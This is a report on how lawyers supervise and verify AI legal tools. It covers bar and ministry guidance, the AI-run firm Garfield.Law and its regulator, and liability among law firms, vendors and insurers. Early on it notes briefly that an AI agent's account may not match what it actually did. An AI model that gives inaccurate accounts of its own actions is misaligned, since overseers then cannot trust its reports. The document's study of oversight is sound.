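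The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, give agentic AI and "systems authorized to act" their own guideline, 9E. Guideline 9D covers the supervision of "nonlawyers, vendors, and automated systems", while verification of AI-assisted work comes under a separate heading, diligence. This arrangement suggests that a New York lawyer has to supervise an agent as well as check its output.

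Grouping software with nonlawyers makes sense for assigning responsibility, since the lawyer answers for both, but it helps less with supervision. A partner can learn something by asking a paralegal why an amendment is in a particular file. An agent's explanation may not describe what it actually did, so a record of its actions is better evidence.

### Singapore's guide: matching review to risk

The *Guide for Using Generative AI in the Legal Sector*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Law on 6 March 2026, gives more detailed advice on how much to check. The non-binding guide tells legal professionals to apply oversight that is "sufficient for the nature and risk level of the task". Its decision diagram distinguishes two levels.

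With a human in the loop, a legal professional reviews each output, including its facts, citations and reasoning, before using it. The guide recommends this for work that needs legal judgment and accountability. With a human on the loop, the system mostly runs by itself while a person makes supervisory checks or uses "structured sampling", and steps in when something looks wrong. This suits lower-risk or operational tasks whose results are easy to reverse or correct.

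The diagram's questions include whether the output is for internal or external use, whether it has legal implications, whether courts, regulators or clients will scrutinise it, and whether it is easy to correct. The worked examples group commercial contracts with court submissions and legal advice, but put document and contract review with routine client updates and scheduling, apparently as lower-risk work.

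That second grouping seems too simple for risk ratings. If the 400 contracts are already in force and the company only wants to know which to renegotiate first, a wrong green rating delays a negotiation and the lawyer can correct it later, so checking a sample would be reasonable. If the company is about to sign the payroll contract, or buy a business that depends on the 400, a wrong green rating may commit it to terms it can't undo. The same tool and the same rating would then need a human in the loop. The diagram's question about reversibility gives the right answer in both cases, so it seems a better guide than the list of examples.

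The guide also advises lawyers to check more carefully when they work outside their own field, because they are less likely to recognise a convincing mistake there. Citations and activity logs can make review faster, as the guide suggests. It suggests the same of confidence scores, but in the tests described earlier these were poor indicators of which answers were wrong.

Its sample documents are stricter than its diagram. Under the sample handbook, employees "review and verify all content" from AI tools before they use it, and in the sample engagement letter the firm promises clients that qualified professionals review all outputs. A firm that used this letter but checked only a sample of its green ratings, as the diagram allows for lower-risk work, would break its promise to the client.

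The guide's examples from firms and companies are more about preparing for AI than checking it. Dentons Rodyk gives employees access to Microsoft Copilot only after in-house training. Rajah & Tann asks whether a tool cites its sources, then tests it with small groups. At WongPartnership, a team from each practice area records what it used a tool for and how well the tool worked, and the firm repeats a survey every year. Google's legal department built an assistant that drafts clauses and negotiation advice with citations to the original documents, and another tool that compares negotiated agreements with the company's guidance. None of the examples includes an error rate or the share of outputs that a lawyer reads.

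### Williams: procedures in place of evidence

That omission is typical, according to Williams, who works at a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo. He examined ten sets of documents that govern or guide the use of AI in New York's courts, including Opinion 512, the state's court rules, bar association reports and training materials. Under these documents together, a lawyer should understand a tool's limits, verify its output to a degree that suits the tool and task, and review the result before certifying it.

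Each of these duties assumes that the lawyer has evidence of how the tool performs on the task at hand. To decide how much to verify, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time. They don't measure how serious the errors are or how easy they are to catch, and their methods differ too much for anyone to combine the results. Experience with one task may not carry over to another. A tool that summarises short documents well may do badly when it drafts arguments from hundreds of pages.

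Williams finds that the institutions know about this gap. In ethics guidance earlier in 2026, New York's bar association acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks weren't available, but still told lawyers to vet tools for "reliability, accuracy, and security". Legal trainers tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. A report advises legal aid organisations to set their own baselines for error rates, although they have less money and expertise for this than almost anyone else in the legal system.

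In place of the missing evidence, the institutions rely on procedures:

- **Policies** require verification without specifying how much. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a law firm had a written policy that required independent verification, and a lawyer still filed invented material.
- **Training** teaches lawyers that tools have limits, but trainers have no body of evidence about what those limits are. The court in *Withers* ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI.
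- **Pilots and local tests** produce results that organisations rarely record or share, and that go out of date when the model changes.
- **Specialists** can advise lawyers on a tool, but they lack the same evidence.
- **Human review and certification** show that someone looked at the output. They don't show that the review would have caught an error.

Similarly, approval by the New York court system's technology department means that a product is technologically safe to use, not that it is suitable for a particular legal task.

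Williams proposes that computer scientists and lawyers build shared tests, organised by task and updated as models change, and software that lets a firm run the same tests on its own confidential documents. Computing researchers did something similar for document review in litigation.

The claim that no body of evidence exists is a little too strong for contract review, because the clause-detection studies report error rates for named models and sometimes for individual types of clause. A lawyer who knows that several models did badly on uncapped liability has a good reason to read those clauses herself. But the studies don't show how often a reviewing lawyer would notice the errors.

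The 400 contracts are also an easier case than the court filings Williams mainly discusses, because the lawyer can estimate the error rate from a sample. Opinion 512's test is a basic version of this method. Williams is right that the estimate helps nobody else unless the lawyer publishes it.

Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification costly. The right-hand column applies them to the 400 contracts.

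| Option | What the lawyer does with the 400 contracts |
|---|---|
| Decline the task | Tells the company that she can't do the review |
| Do without the tool | Reads all 400, in about 400 hours |
| Divide the task, and use the tool only where it has a known record and she can check it | Has the tool list the governing law clauses, and spends 15 minutes on the liability and indemnity terms in each contract (100 hours) |
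| Use the tool and verify everything | Reads nearly all 400 and checks the ratings as well |
| Use the tool, verify part of its work and accept the remaining risk | Reads 40 and checks the flagged clauses in 54 others, in about 54 hours |

Williams considers all five options compatible with the duties, although some may leave the lawyer open to a claim. The lawyer can't rely on the tool without checking anything. On a strict reading, California's March draft would have ruled out the last of the five. The third looks best if the company mainly fears a few expensive clauses, because a lawyer would look for them in every contract. The lawyer could still miss an unusual risk elsewhere, such as an exclusivity clause that prevents the company from using other suppliers.

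### Does checking use up the time that AI saves?

The fourth option in the table takes at least as long as working without the tool. Williams cites this problem as the "verification-value paradox". As AI makes drafting more efficient, the pressure to verify its output by hand grows, which often leaves little net gain. Stephens makes a similar argument about AI agents.

The argument is strongest when a lawyer has to repeat the task to check the AI's work, as with a green rating or an open-ended legal opinion, and weakest when the lawyer can confirm a finding from a short quotation.

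The measured time savings don't support the paradox as a general rule. In the Los Angeles default judgment trial, students with the tool worked about a quarter faster, including checking time, but they missed some of its mistakes, so the savings reflect only partial verification. Students who audited cases for the same study took more than twice as long per case as the trial's unaided students, so a court that wanted this level of care for every recommendation would lose the time savings.

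The small highlighting experiment by Norkute and colleagues suggested that checking time also depends on the tool's design. Ashurst's finding that AI halved drafting time is harder to use, because a senior lawyer may spend the time saved reviewing the draft. Many legal departments couldn't tell from their own records whether AI saved time overall. In a 2026 survey that Williams cites, 83% of in-house legal leaders couldn't measure whether their AI spending was working.

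For the 400 contracts, the lighter check saves about 340 hours compared with reading nearly everything, or $102,000 at $300 an hour. The company accepts up to about 27 wrong ratings that a full reading might have caught. Even with all 27, the lighter check is cheaper unless the errors cost more than about $3,800 each on average. Most errors in small supplier contracts probably cost less, but a single unlimited indemnity could cost far more than the whole saving, so the company should spend some of the 340 hours searching specifically for such clauses.

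How lawyers charge affects how much they check. California's guidance lets attorneys bill for the time they spend reviewing AI output, and suggests flat fees as an alternative for predictable work. New York's bar association has told lawyers not to bill clients for time AI saved, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more by checking more, so the client may pay for reading that adds little. Under a flat fee, every hour of checking reduces the firm's profit, and the client can't easily tell whether a lawyer read 40 contracts or none. A client who pays a flat fee should therefore ask the firm to state in writing how much checking it will do.

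## A law firm built on AI: Garfield.Law and its regulator

Garfield.Law charges a flat £7.50 for a formal letter demanding payment, so it has very little money to spend on checking each letter. The firm recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000 for businesses in England and Wales, and AI does most of the work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors there, licensed the firm on 14 March 2025, according to the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. The SRA announced the decision that May and called Garfield the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised.

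Philip Young, a commercial litigator for 25 years, founded the firm with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young had often helped his brother-in-law, a plumber, chase customers who didn't pay. Other law firms can also use the system and send its letters under their own names.

### From the invoice to the hearing

Young has described the process in several interviews, including one with The Geek in Review (2025), a legal technology podcast, and on the firm's own podcast, Garfield AI's *Litigating AI*:

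1. The client uploads the unpaid invoice and any written contract. The system checks whether it can handle the debt, which it can't if the sum is over £10,000, the debt is too old (usually more than six years) or the contract requires arbitration. If the debtor is a company, the system also looks up its accounts to see whether it could pay.
2. The client chooses between a polite reminder for £2 and a letter before action, the formal demand that comes before a lawsuit, for £7.50.
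3. If the debtor replies, the system asks the client for any missing facts and drafts a response.
4. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the system drafts the claim and sends it to the court electronically.
5. If the debtor ignores the claim, the system applies for default judgment. If the debtor admits the debt but asks for time, it helps the client to respond. If the debtor defends the claim, it guides the client through a compulsory telephone mediation and the exchange of documents.
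6. For the hearing, which usually lasts an hour, it prepares the file of evidence, a written outline of the argument and a note on how to behave in court. A person has to present the case.

The client must approve every step. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that the system shows the client its account of the facts before a letter goes out, and that the letter tells the debtor Garfield is an AI system. The system also can't propose case law, because the SRA considers this a high-risk area for language models. This restriction removes the most common cause of court sanctions against lawyers who used AI, and it does so without requiring anyone to check citations.

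The Law Gazette describes client approval and the ban on case law as conditions set by the SRA. But the public register lists only the general conditions that apply to licensed firms, so the two limits may be features of the system that the SRA assessed rather than terms of the licence. The difference would matter if Garfield later wanted to relax either limit.

Client approval works well for facts. A plumber knows whether the invoice was for £2,000 and when it was due, and can correct the system if it misread either. But the plumber is much less likely to notice if the claim leaves out something a judge would need.

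A television test found this kind of weakness. Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur* reports that Channel 4 had Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepare a claim for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took under ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who didn't know which was which, preferred the trainee's documents because they included more information. She called Garfield's "a good attempt" but thought the judge would have to ask quite a few questions. This was only one claim, and the supervisor may have preferred a style she had taught, but a client reading only Garfield's draft would have had nothing to compare it with.

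### Who checks the documents

At the launch in May 2025, Young told The Geek in Review, "I'm checking everything". He planned to eventually check only a sample, and said the regulator expected this too. In its announcement, the SRA mentioned only "greater oversight" during the launch phase. Neither Young nor the SRA gave a date or number of cases after which he would stop checking everything.

Young was still reviewing all outputs that August, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Garfield Law*. After a High Court ruling on supervision in September, he wrote that a qualified solicitor "checks each document before it is sent". He told Legal Futures that he was that solicitor, and that he would recruit others if the volume became too much for him. Garfield doesn't appear to have announced a switch to sampling since then.

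Robbie (2026) contradicts this account in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, writing that no lawyer oversaw the pre-trial work in a claim that Garfield's client won in 2026. Young's account is first-hand and seems more likely to be right, although it also suits the firm. Robbie may have meant that no lawyer drafted the documents.

Garfield.Law still has few enough claims for one solicitor to check them all rather than a sample. By mid-2026, clients had started more than 600 claims in just over a year, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. That is a little over two per working day. With ten times as many claims and 15 minutes for each, checking would take more than five hours a day.

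The prices put pressure on checking sooner. At the £225 an hour charged for the trainee in the Channel 4 test, £7.50 pays for two minutes of checking and £2 for about half a minute. The £100 fee for preparing a claim, before tax, pays for 27 minutes. A solicitor could check a claim properly in that time, but could hardly check a letter properly in two minutes or less unless software had already confirmed the names, dates and sums.

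The SRA says that "named regulated solicitors" are responsible for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong. The publicly identified solicitor is Young, whom the register lists as head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. He is also the chief executive and the firm's compliance officer, and he supplied the legal rules the software follows. If he has misunderstood a rule, the software could repeat his mistake and he could miss it when he reviews the output. The firm had four solicitors and a barrister at launch, according to Legal Futures, so another lawyer could recheck some of the documents Young approves.

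### Which cases a sample would leave out

Young plans to concentrate on the riskiest cases, which he takes to be the defended ones. He says letters resolve about 70% to 80% of debts, and cites official statistics that only 2% to 5% of cases are defended. Out of 1,000 debts, 200 to 300 would therefore go to court. If the 2% to 5% applies to claims that reach court, 4 to 15 of them would be defended, few enough for a solicitor to read them all in full.

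This protects clients where the arguments are hardest, but it also means the solicitor reviews cases that an opponent and a judge are already checking for mistakes. When a debtor never responds, perhaps nobody outside the firm reads the claim closely. The Los Angeles audit found errors in many such cases, although the rate at Garfield could be very different. To find out, the firm would need to review a random sample of its default judgments as well as the defended cases.

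Young argues that Garfield is good for defendants too, because they receive properly presented claims in an area where many people fill in the forms themselves. That is plausible for most debtors, but proper presentation doesn't help someone who ignores a claim for the wrong amount.

### Why small debts suit this model

Long calls a small debt claim a series of "closed problem spaces", meaning each step has a limited range of inputs and outcomes. The court's procedure fixes the order of the steps, and most disputes are about facts, not law. Many of the documents follow templates, so Young expects the firm can measure their accuracy statistically with enough cases.

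Ordinary software can also handle a closed problem. Garfield uses language models to read documents and draft text, but fixed rules control what the models can do. A model might extract the sum and the due date from an invoice, and conventional code then checks that the sum is within the £10,000 limit and that the debt isn't too old. A solicitor can test such a rule once and rely on it in every case, as long as the model extracted the right facts. Long says the team spends most of its time on testing, which includes having a language model play a client whose claim may or may not be valid.

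The payroll contract's "high risk" rating is a judgment, so software can't check it against a fixed figure like the £10,000 limit. Mistakes in the rating also take longer to appear. It is usually clear within months whether a debtor will pay, object or stay silent, but a bad liability clause may do no harm for years.

The low limit also makes sampling safer than for supplier contracts, where one missed indemnity can be ruinous. A mistake in a small claim will rarely cost the client more than the debt and the fees, partly because the loser usually doesn't pay the winner's legal costs. A counterclaim could add to the loss, which is a good reason to read every defended case.

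Young accepts that the model has limits. The system turns away clients who try to bring other types of claim, and in *Litigating AI* he says that the language models of the time couldn't handle claims worth hundreds of thousands of pounds. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an open-ended question would still be open-ended with a better model.

### The first trial and the published results

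Garfield's first trial win was harder than its typical case. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, claimed unpaid fees from a hospitality business under an oral agreement, and the business counterclaimed. Slaughter and May report that she used Garfield for everything from the first letter to four witness statements and the trial file. A barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case at a three-hour hearing, and she won £7,000, according to the Law Gazette.

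In an interview with China Newsweek (2026), Taquidir said that she brought 150 pages of evidence, including WhatsApp messages and bank records, while the other side brought five pages. She had paid Garfield about £400 by the time the court set a hearing date, and the court fees came to £800. A traditional firm would have charged £1,500 to £3,000. The win shows that the system can prepare a disputed claim well enough for a barrister to present it, but it is little evidence of how often the documents contain mistakes, especially since Li read the file before the judge did.

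Garfield says it has recovered or resolved more than £500,000 for its clients. Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery* describes a transport consultancy that recovered about £7,000 after sending a single £7.50 letter. Neither the firm nor the SRA seems to have published an error rate or the number of complaints, although Young said at launch that the firm could "track mathematically the quality of the results".

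### Mazur and the SRA's new guidance

In September 2025, the High Court held in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* that an employee who isn't authorised to conduct litigation, such as a paralegal, can't do so even under a solicitor's supervision. Young told Legal IT Insider that law firms then approached Garfield about replacing such staff with AI.

Young argued that the ruling didn't affect Garfield because software isn't a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so can't conduct litigation. Yet he had told The Geek in Review that Garfield needed a licence because it conducted litigation. The two statements are consistent if Young conducts the litigation and uses the software as a tool, but that becomes harder to argue as he reads fewer of the documents.

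A Court of Appeal ruling on 31 March 2026 made the plan for sampling easier to defend. In *Mazur & others v CILEX & others*, the court held that unauthorised people may carry out litigation work on behalf of an authorised individual who has put appropriate supervision and delegation in place (Miller and Nelson, 2026). The ruling doesn't settle how this applies to software. According to a Law Gazette article, the Act doesn't define when an AI system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts, in substance, to run part of the case.

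The SRA (2026) updated its supervision guidance on 12 June. Solicitors can now supervise through defined work processes and case management systems, as well as by looking at individual files, if they have clear escalation procedures and track how matters progress (Legal Futures). They may use AI to support supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work (Legal Futures, *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*). In some cases, the supervisor might need to be aware of every file (Taddia, 2026, *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To Risk After Mazur*). Firms should also record their arrangements and the risk-based reasons for them (Solicitor News, *SRA updates supervision guidance following Mazur ruling*).

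Garfield could probably fit a sampling scheme within this guidance if it wrote down which documents it would stop reading and why. Letters before action would be the easiest to start with. Young cites a 2023 High Court case, *Baxter v Doble*, as authority that work before a lawsuit isn't conducting litigation. The solicitors would still be responsible for the letters, because the SRA's announcement covers every output.

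### Other firms with the same regulator

In February 2026, the SRA authorised LawFairy, which sells £149 reports on whether people qualify for British visas, settlement or nationality. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) describes the service as delivered entirely through AI, but LawFairy's founder, Raj Panasar, avoids that term because the system contains no language model. It applies coded legal rules, so the same facts always produce the same result. Panasar says that thousands of tests, some by immigration lawyers, have made ongoing supervision unnecessary (Legal Futures, *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*).

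That goes further than Garfield's plan and seems too confident. A fixed rule can't invent anything, but if it is coded wrongly, it gives the same wrong answer to every client it applies to. Immigration rules also change, and Panasar has to notice each change and update the code. An occasional check by another lawyer would be a small burden compared with a series of wrong visa reports.

The SRA has also begun to speak out more about AI in ordinary law firms. According to New Law Journal, it received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, and issued a warning that covered invented material and confidential data. It still encourages new uses of AI, and says that in June it joined an advisory "AI Growth Lab" meant to support responsible adoption.

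### The arguments for and against

The SRA's main argument is access to justice. Its chief executive, Paul Philip, said that with so many people and small businesses struggling to get legal help, "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge". Young cites estimates that between £6 billion and more than £23 billion of small debts go uncollected each year. He also says regulators and judges worry about people turning to general chatbots instead. Unlike chatbot users, Garfield's clients have a solicitor to hold responsible, along with compulsory insurance.

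Most of the benefit is still to come. The £500,000 that Garfield has recovered or resolved is less than 0.01% of the lowest estimate. To make a real difference, the firm would have to handle far more work than one solicitor can check, so the checking arrangement that reassured people at launch is the one most likely to change. The Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) quotes Ian Jeffery, head of the Law Society of England and Wales, who welcomed the authorisation as a milestone but called safeguards essential.

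Garfield's plan to send out legal documents that no lawyer has read is unusual for a regulated firm. Some critics still doubt that its model is new. Artificial Lawyer's *Is Garfield the '1st AI-Driven Law Firm' A Big Deal?* (2025) notes that many firms already use AI to produce work that a lawyer then signs off, which is a fair description of how Garfield worked at launch.

Panasar raises the more basic objection that language models give statistically likely answers and are "fundamentally unsuitable for regulated legal work", where an outcome is either right or wrong. Garfield replies that it uses fixed rules to make the decisions that have a definite answer. Taquidir's claim would also be hard to decide by rules alone, because it depended on what two people had agreed in conversation.

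Young says the SRA told him that the system only had to perform at least as well as a reasonably competent human. That standard is sensible, because human lawyers also make mistakes in small claims. But the only direct comparison to have attracted much attention so far is the Channel 4 test, which Garfield lost. Garfield could provide a better comparison by having an outside solicitor grade a random sample of its claims, mixed with claims drafted by people, without telling the solicitor which were which.

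## Who bears the loss from a wrong rating: vendors, lawyers and insurers

A mistake in a commercial contract can cost far more than one in the small claims Garfield handles. The law firm, the tool's vendor and the insurer may each have reasons not to pay.

Suppose a law firm uses an AI tool to review a supply contract for a company. In one clause, the company promises to cover any third party's claim against the supplier, without limit. The company's playbook allows such an indemnity only if it is capped at $200,000, but the tool rates the clause green and the lawyer approves the rating. Two years later, the company has to pay $1 million under the indemnity. With the cap it would have paid $200,000, so the wrong rating cost it up to $800,000.

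### The client's claim against the law firm

The company's best claim is against the firm, for negligence. The company has to prove that the lawyer did worse than a reasonably competent lawyer would have, and that this caused the loss.

Under the *Bolam* test in England, a professional isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. The later *Bolitho* case also requires that opinion to withstand logical analysis, as Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains. A lawyer might pass both tests if she checked only a sample of the green ratings on small contracts already in force. She would struggle to defend approving an important contract for signature without reading its indemnity, which she could have found with a text search.

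The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI in July 2026. It isn't binding, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce considers a professional who doesn't oversee an AI system's outputs "likely to be found negligent". It says professionals should also research a tool before using it for clients, make sure someone has tested it for the task, and be able to explain to clients in broad terms how it works. A lawyer who did all this could more reasonably rely on the tool, but if it rated an indemnity wrongly, she would still have to explain why she hadn't read the clause herself.

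An American court may admit a lawyer's failure to follow bar guidance as evidence of negligence, according to National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. The guidance could also help a lawyer who had tested the tool on similar contracts, because she could cite the ABA's view that good test results may justify less checking.

The company also has to show what would have happened if the lawyer had objected to the clause, since the supplier might have refused any limit. English courts can award damages for a lost chance. In *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), solicitors hadn't warned a buyer that it was losing contractual protection, and the Court of Appeal allowed a claim for the lost chance to negotiate better terms. In California, under *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the client must prove that a better result was more likely than not.

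Replacing a junior lawyer with a tool could leave the client worse off. If a junior carelessly rates an indemnity clause green, the firm is liable for the junior's negligence, even if the supervising partner was careful. But as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, AI isn't a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its mistakes. If the partner supervised the tool reasonably and still missed the error, the firm could argue that no human was at fault.

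The company would reply that the firm promised competent work, whether a person or an AI did it. Flenley (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence*, asks whether courts should judge AI's legal work by the standard of a reasonably competent human solicitor. That standard seems right, because the client hired the firm for a competent review and usually had no say in how the firm staffed it. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) likewise concludes, from the taskforce's statement, that AI doesn't lower the professional standard.

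### Whether avoiding AI could be negligent

The taskforce also accepts that a professional could be negligent for not using AI. Its example for lawyers is a solicitor in a large commercial case who doesn't advise the client to consider an AI tool for reviewing a huge set of documents. The duty there is to raise the option, which the client could still refuse. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* lists factors that could matter, including whether AI would have improved quality, cut costs or reduced the risk of error, but concludes that AI isn't generally mandatory yet.

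Eileen Garczynski, an American insurance specialist who surveys malpractice insurers every year, told New England Biz Law Update that none of them is seeing claims about failure to use AI yet (*Experts foresee possible legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI*, 2026). In the same article, the lawyer Brian Lamoureux doubts that clients could prove causation, because they would have to show that a particular tool and prompt would have changed the outcome.

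In contract review, it seems possible to test whether AI would have caught a clause that a lawyer missed on her own, such as an unlimited indemnity. An expert could run the contract through the tools available at the time and count how often they flagged the clause, though this would get harder as vendors retired those models. But a client could more easily argue that the lawyer should have read the clause. Failure to use AI is more likely to matter where reading everything would be impractical, such as in a review of 4,000 contracts before a takeover.

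### What the vendors' terms exclude

The firm might try to recover what it pays the company from the vendor, but the public terms of two widely marketed legal AI products make this difficult. In the table, the firm pays $60,000 a year for the tool.

| | Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026) | Spellbook's *Terms of Service* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the output | "not legal advice" | Not "formal legal advice" |
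| Accuracy | Output may contain errors or "may be incomplete" | No promise that the content is accurate or relevant |
| What the vendor promises | Professional service that matches its documentation in all material respects | Professional service that meets any agreed specifications |
| Excluded losses | Indirect and consequential losses, with "other economic loss" among the examples | Lost profits, lost business, and indirect and consequential losses |
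| General limit on liability | 12 months' fees or $250,000, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees |
| Most this firm could recover | $250,000 | $60,000 |

The firm would probably recover much less than these limits, because neither vendor promises correct ratings. Its best argument would be that the tool didn't work as documented, for example if the vendor had written that it flags every indemnity without a limit. The vendor could then argue that the firm's payment to the company is an excluded indirect loss. Spellbook also disclaims all liability for decisions customers make in reliance on its output. An English court can strike down unreasonable limits in standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, but judges are reluctant to do so for businesses that could have negotiated or bought another product.

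Spellbook's terms require customers to have a qualified lawyer review the output "when appropriate". On its help page, Spellbook tells users that a lawyer should "always" review it. In the example, a lawyer approved the rating, so the dispute would be about whether a quick approval counts as a review.

The terms could even make the law firm pay for a claim against the vendor. Spellbook's customers must cover third-party claims that arise from misuse of the product, including claims alleging conduct that would breach the duty to review. Harvey's customers must cover third-party claims "arising from or relating to" the documents they upload. If the company sued the vendor over its own contract, the vendor could try to recover the cost from the firm. The firm would reply that these clauses are meant for problems such as copyright infringement, but their wording isn't limited to those.

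General chatbots have disclaimers too, which Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) describes as a way for model makers to limit their liability. OpenAI changed its policies on legal advice in October 2025, but ChatGPT still drafts contracts on request.

### Suing the vendor directly

The company has no contract with the vendor, so it would need to claim negligence. English courts seldom compensate purely financial loss in negligence unless the defendant took on responsibility towards the person who suffered it. A vendor that expects a lawyer to check its output can argue that it took on no responsibility towards the lawyer's client.

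The taskforce's statement gives the company some hope. Whittaker, who was in the expert group that supported the drafting, summarises it as finding that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for unforeseeable uses. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, application developers may owe duties if they know customers will use their product in a specific context. The maker of a contract review tool is therefore more exposed to liability than the maker of the language model behind it.

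Human review reduces this exposure. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that much depends on how autonomous the AI is and on "the degree of supervision" that someone exercised or should have exercised. A vendor whose tool sends contracts rated green straight to signature would find it harder to blame the lack of a lawyer's check.

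If the vendor is liable to the company, the law firm could ask a court under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 to make the vendor pay part of the damages. The vendor would probably rely on its contract with the firm to limit that share. A court can also reduce a claimant's damages if the claimant was careless. The taskforce's examples include a commercial user who ignores a system's warnings, so a company that bought the tool itself and skipped the recommended legal review would have a weaker claim.

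### What insurers cover and what claims they see

The firm's professional indemnity insurance (professional liability insurance in the US) is likely to pay most of what the firm owes. Most law firm policies have no express AI exclusion, according to IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*. Garczynski tells policyholders that their insurance covers claims over the use or misuse of AI, because the lawyers were using it to provide professional services.

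According to the IA Magazine article, underwriters also expect to cover firms that use AI "appropriately". Unless the policy contains an exclusion, an insurer would have little basis for treating careless approval of an AI rating differently from careless reading. The condition could still be worrying, since firms buy this insurance to cover their mistakes, so a firm could ask its insurer to confirm in writing before renewal that it would treat the two alike.

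The figures in the table exclude legal costs and are calculated as if the firm pays the first $100,000 of any claim and recovers nothing from the vendor. The result depends heavily on the chance that the supplier would have accepted the $200,000 limit.

| Chance that the supplier would have agreed | Law | Company bears | Law firm bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | England | $520,000 | $100,000 | $380,000 |
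| 60% | California | $200,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| 40% | England | $680,000 | $100,000 | $220,000 |
| 40% | California | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

After paying, the insurer can usually take over the firm's claim against the vendor, but it would face the same exclusions and limits.

Insurers have asked law firms about AI for several years. Their questions give firms an incentive to overstate how thoroughly they check its output. But if a firm says that a lawyer reviews every output when she reads only a sample, its insurer could have grounds to dispute a claim. English solicitors' compulsory insurance largely protects clients from such disputes, although the firm may have to reimburse the insurer in cases of fraud.

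The insurance broker EPIC, where Garczynski works, published her latest survey in 2026. Seven of the 13 insurers surveyed had seen AI-related claims increase over the past year. Together, the 13 insurers cover more than 80% of the 200 largest American law firms. Garczynski told Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, that insurers in earlier surveys were worried about AI but weren't seeing claims.

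The survey counts insurers, not claims, so each insurer's increase could be from one claim to two or from ten to fifty. The published summaries don't define "AI-related", and many of the claims could involve invented citations. No malpractice judgment or named claim over a wrong AI contract rating seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026.

That isn't strong evidence that such losses are rare, since insurers often settle claims privately. Contract mistakes can also be very expensive. In *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the insurers in the survey reported 15 claims of at least $100 million, only one of which appears to have involved litigation work. AI errors in court filings attract the most attention, but an error in a large transaction could cost an insurer much more.

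Insurers also have to consider that one fault in a popular tool could affect many firms at once. Ten firms using the same tool could all approve the same misreading of an indemnity, whereas ten junior lawyers will usually make different mistakes.

### Why the EU's new product liability rules don't help

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof that they were careless. In principle, it therefore covers defective legal tools.

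The company in the example still couldn't use the directive, because only natural persons can claim under it and it doesn't cover purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. A consumer who signed a ruinous lease because a tool rated it green couldn't recover the financial loss under the directive either. Both could still claim under national contract or negligence law, but would usually have to prove a broken promise or carelessness. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

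British law is narrower. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only tangible products, so the taskforce thinks pure software probably falls outside it. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, plans to review the Act.

### Which legal tools are high-risk under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out that it doesn't settle who compensates whom. The Act's strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the high-risk areas in Annex III include the administration of justice, which covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research, interpret or apply the law. This category also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution,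 such as arbitration.

A tool that helps a law firm or company review contracts isn't classed as high-risk, even though it interprets legal text. Classification depends on intended purpose, so almost identical software could be high-risk if the vendor sold it to judges for interpreting contracts. The distinction makes sense in that a judge's decision binds people who never chose the tool, but a wrong rating can also harm a client who didn't know their lawyer used AI.

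For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

The court or other body that uses the system must give the job of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

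If Article 14 applied to the tool in the example, the lawyer might have seen the full indemnity beside its rating, with a warning that the tool does badly on unlimited liability. But Article 14 sets no maximum error rate, so a compliant tool could still rate the clause green. The duty to design for oversight also doesn't make anyone read the clause.

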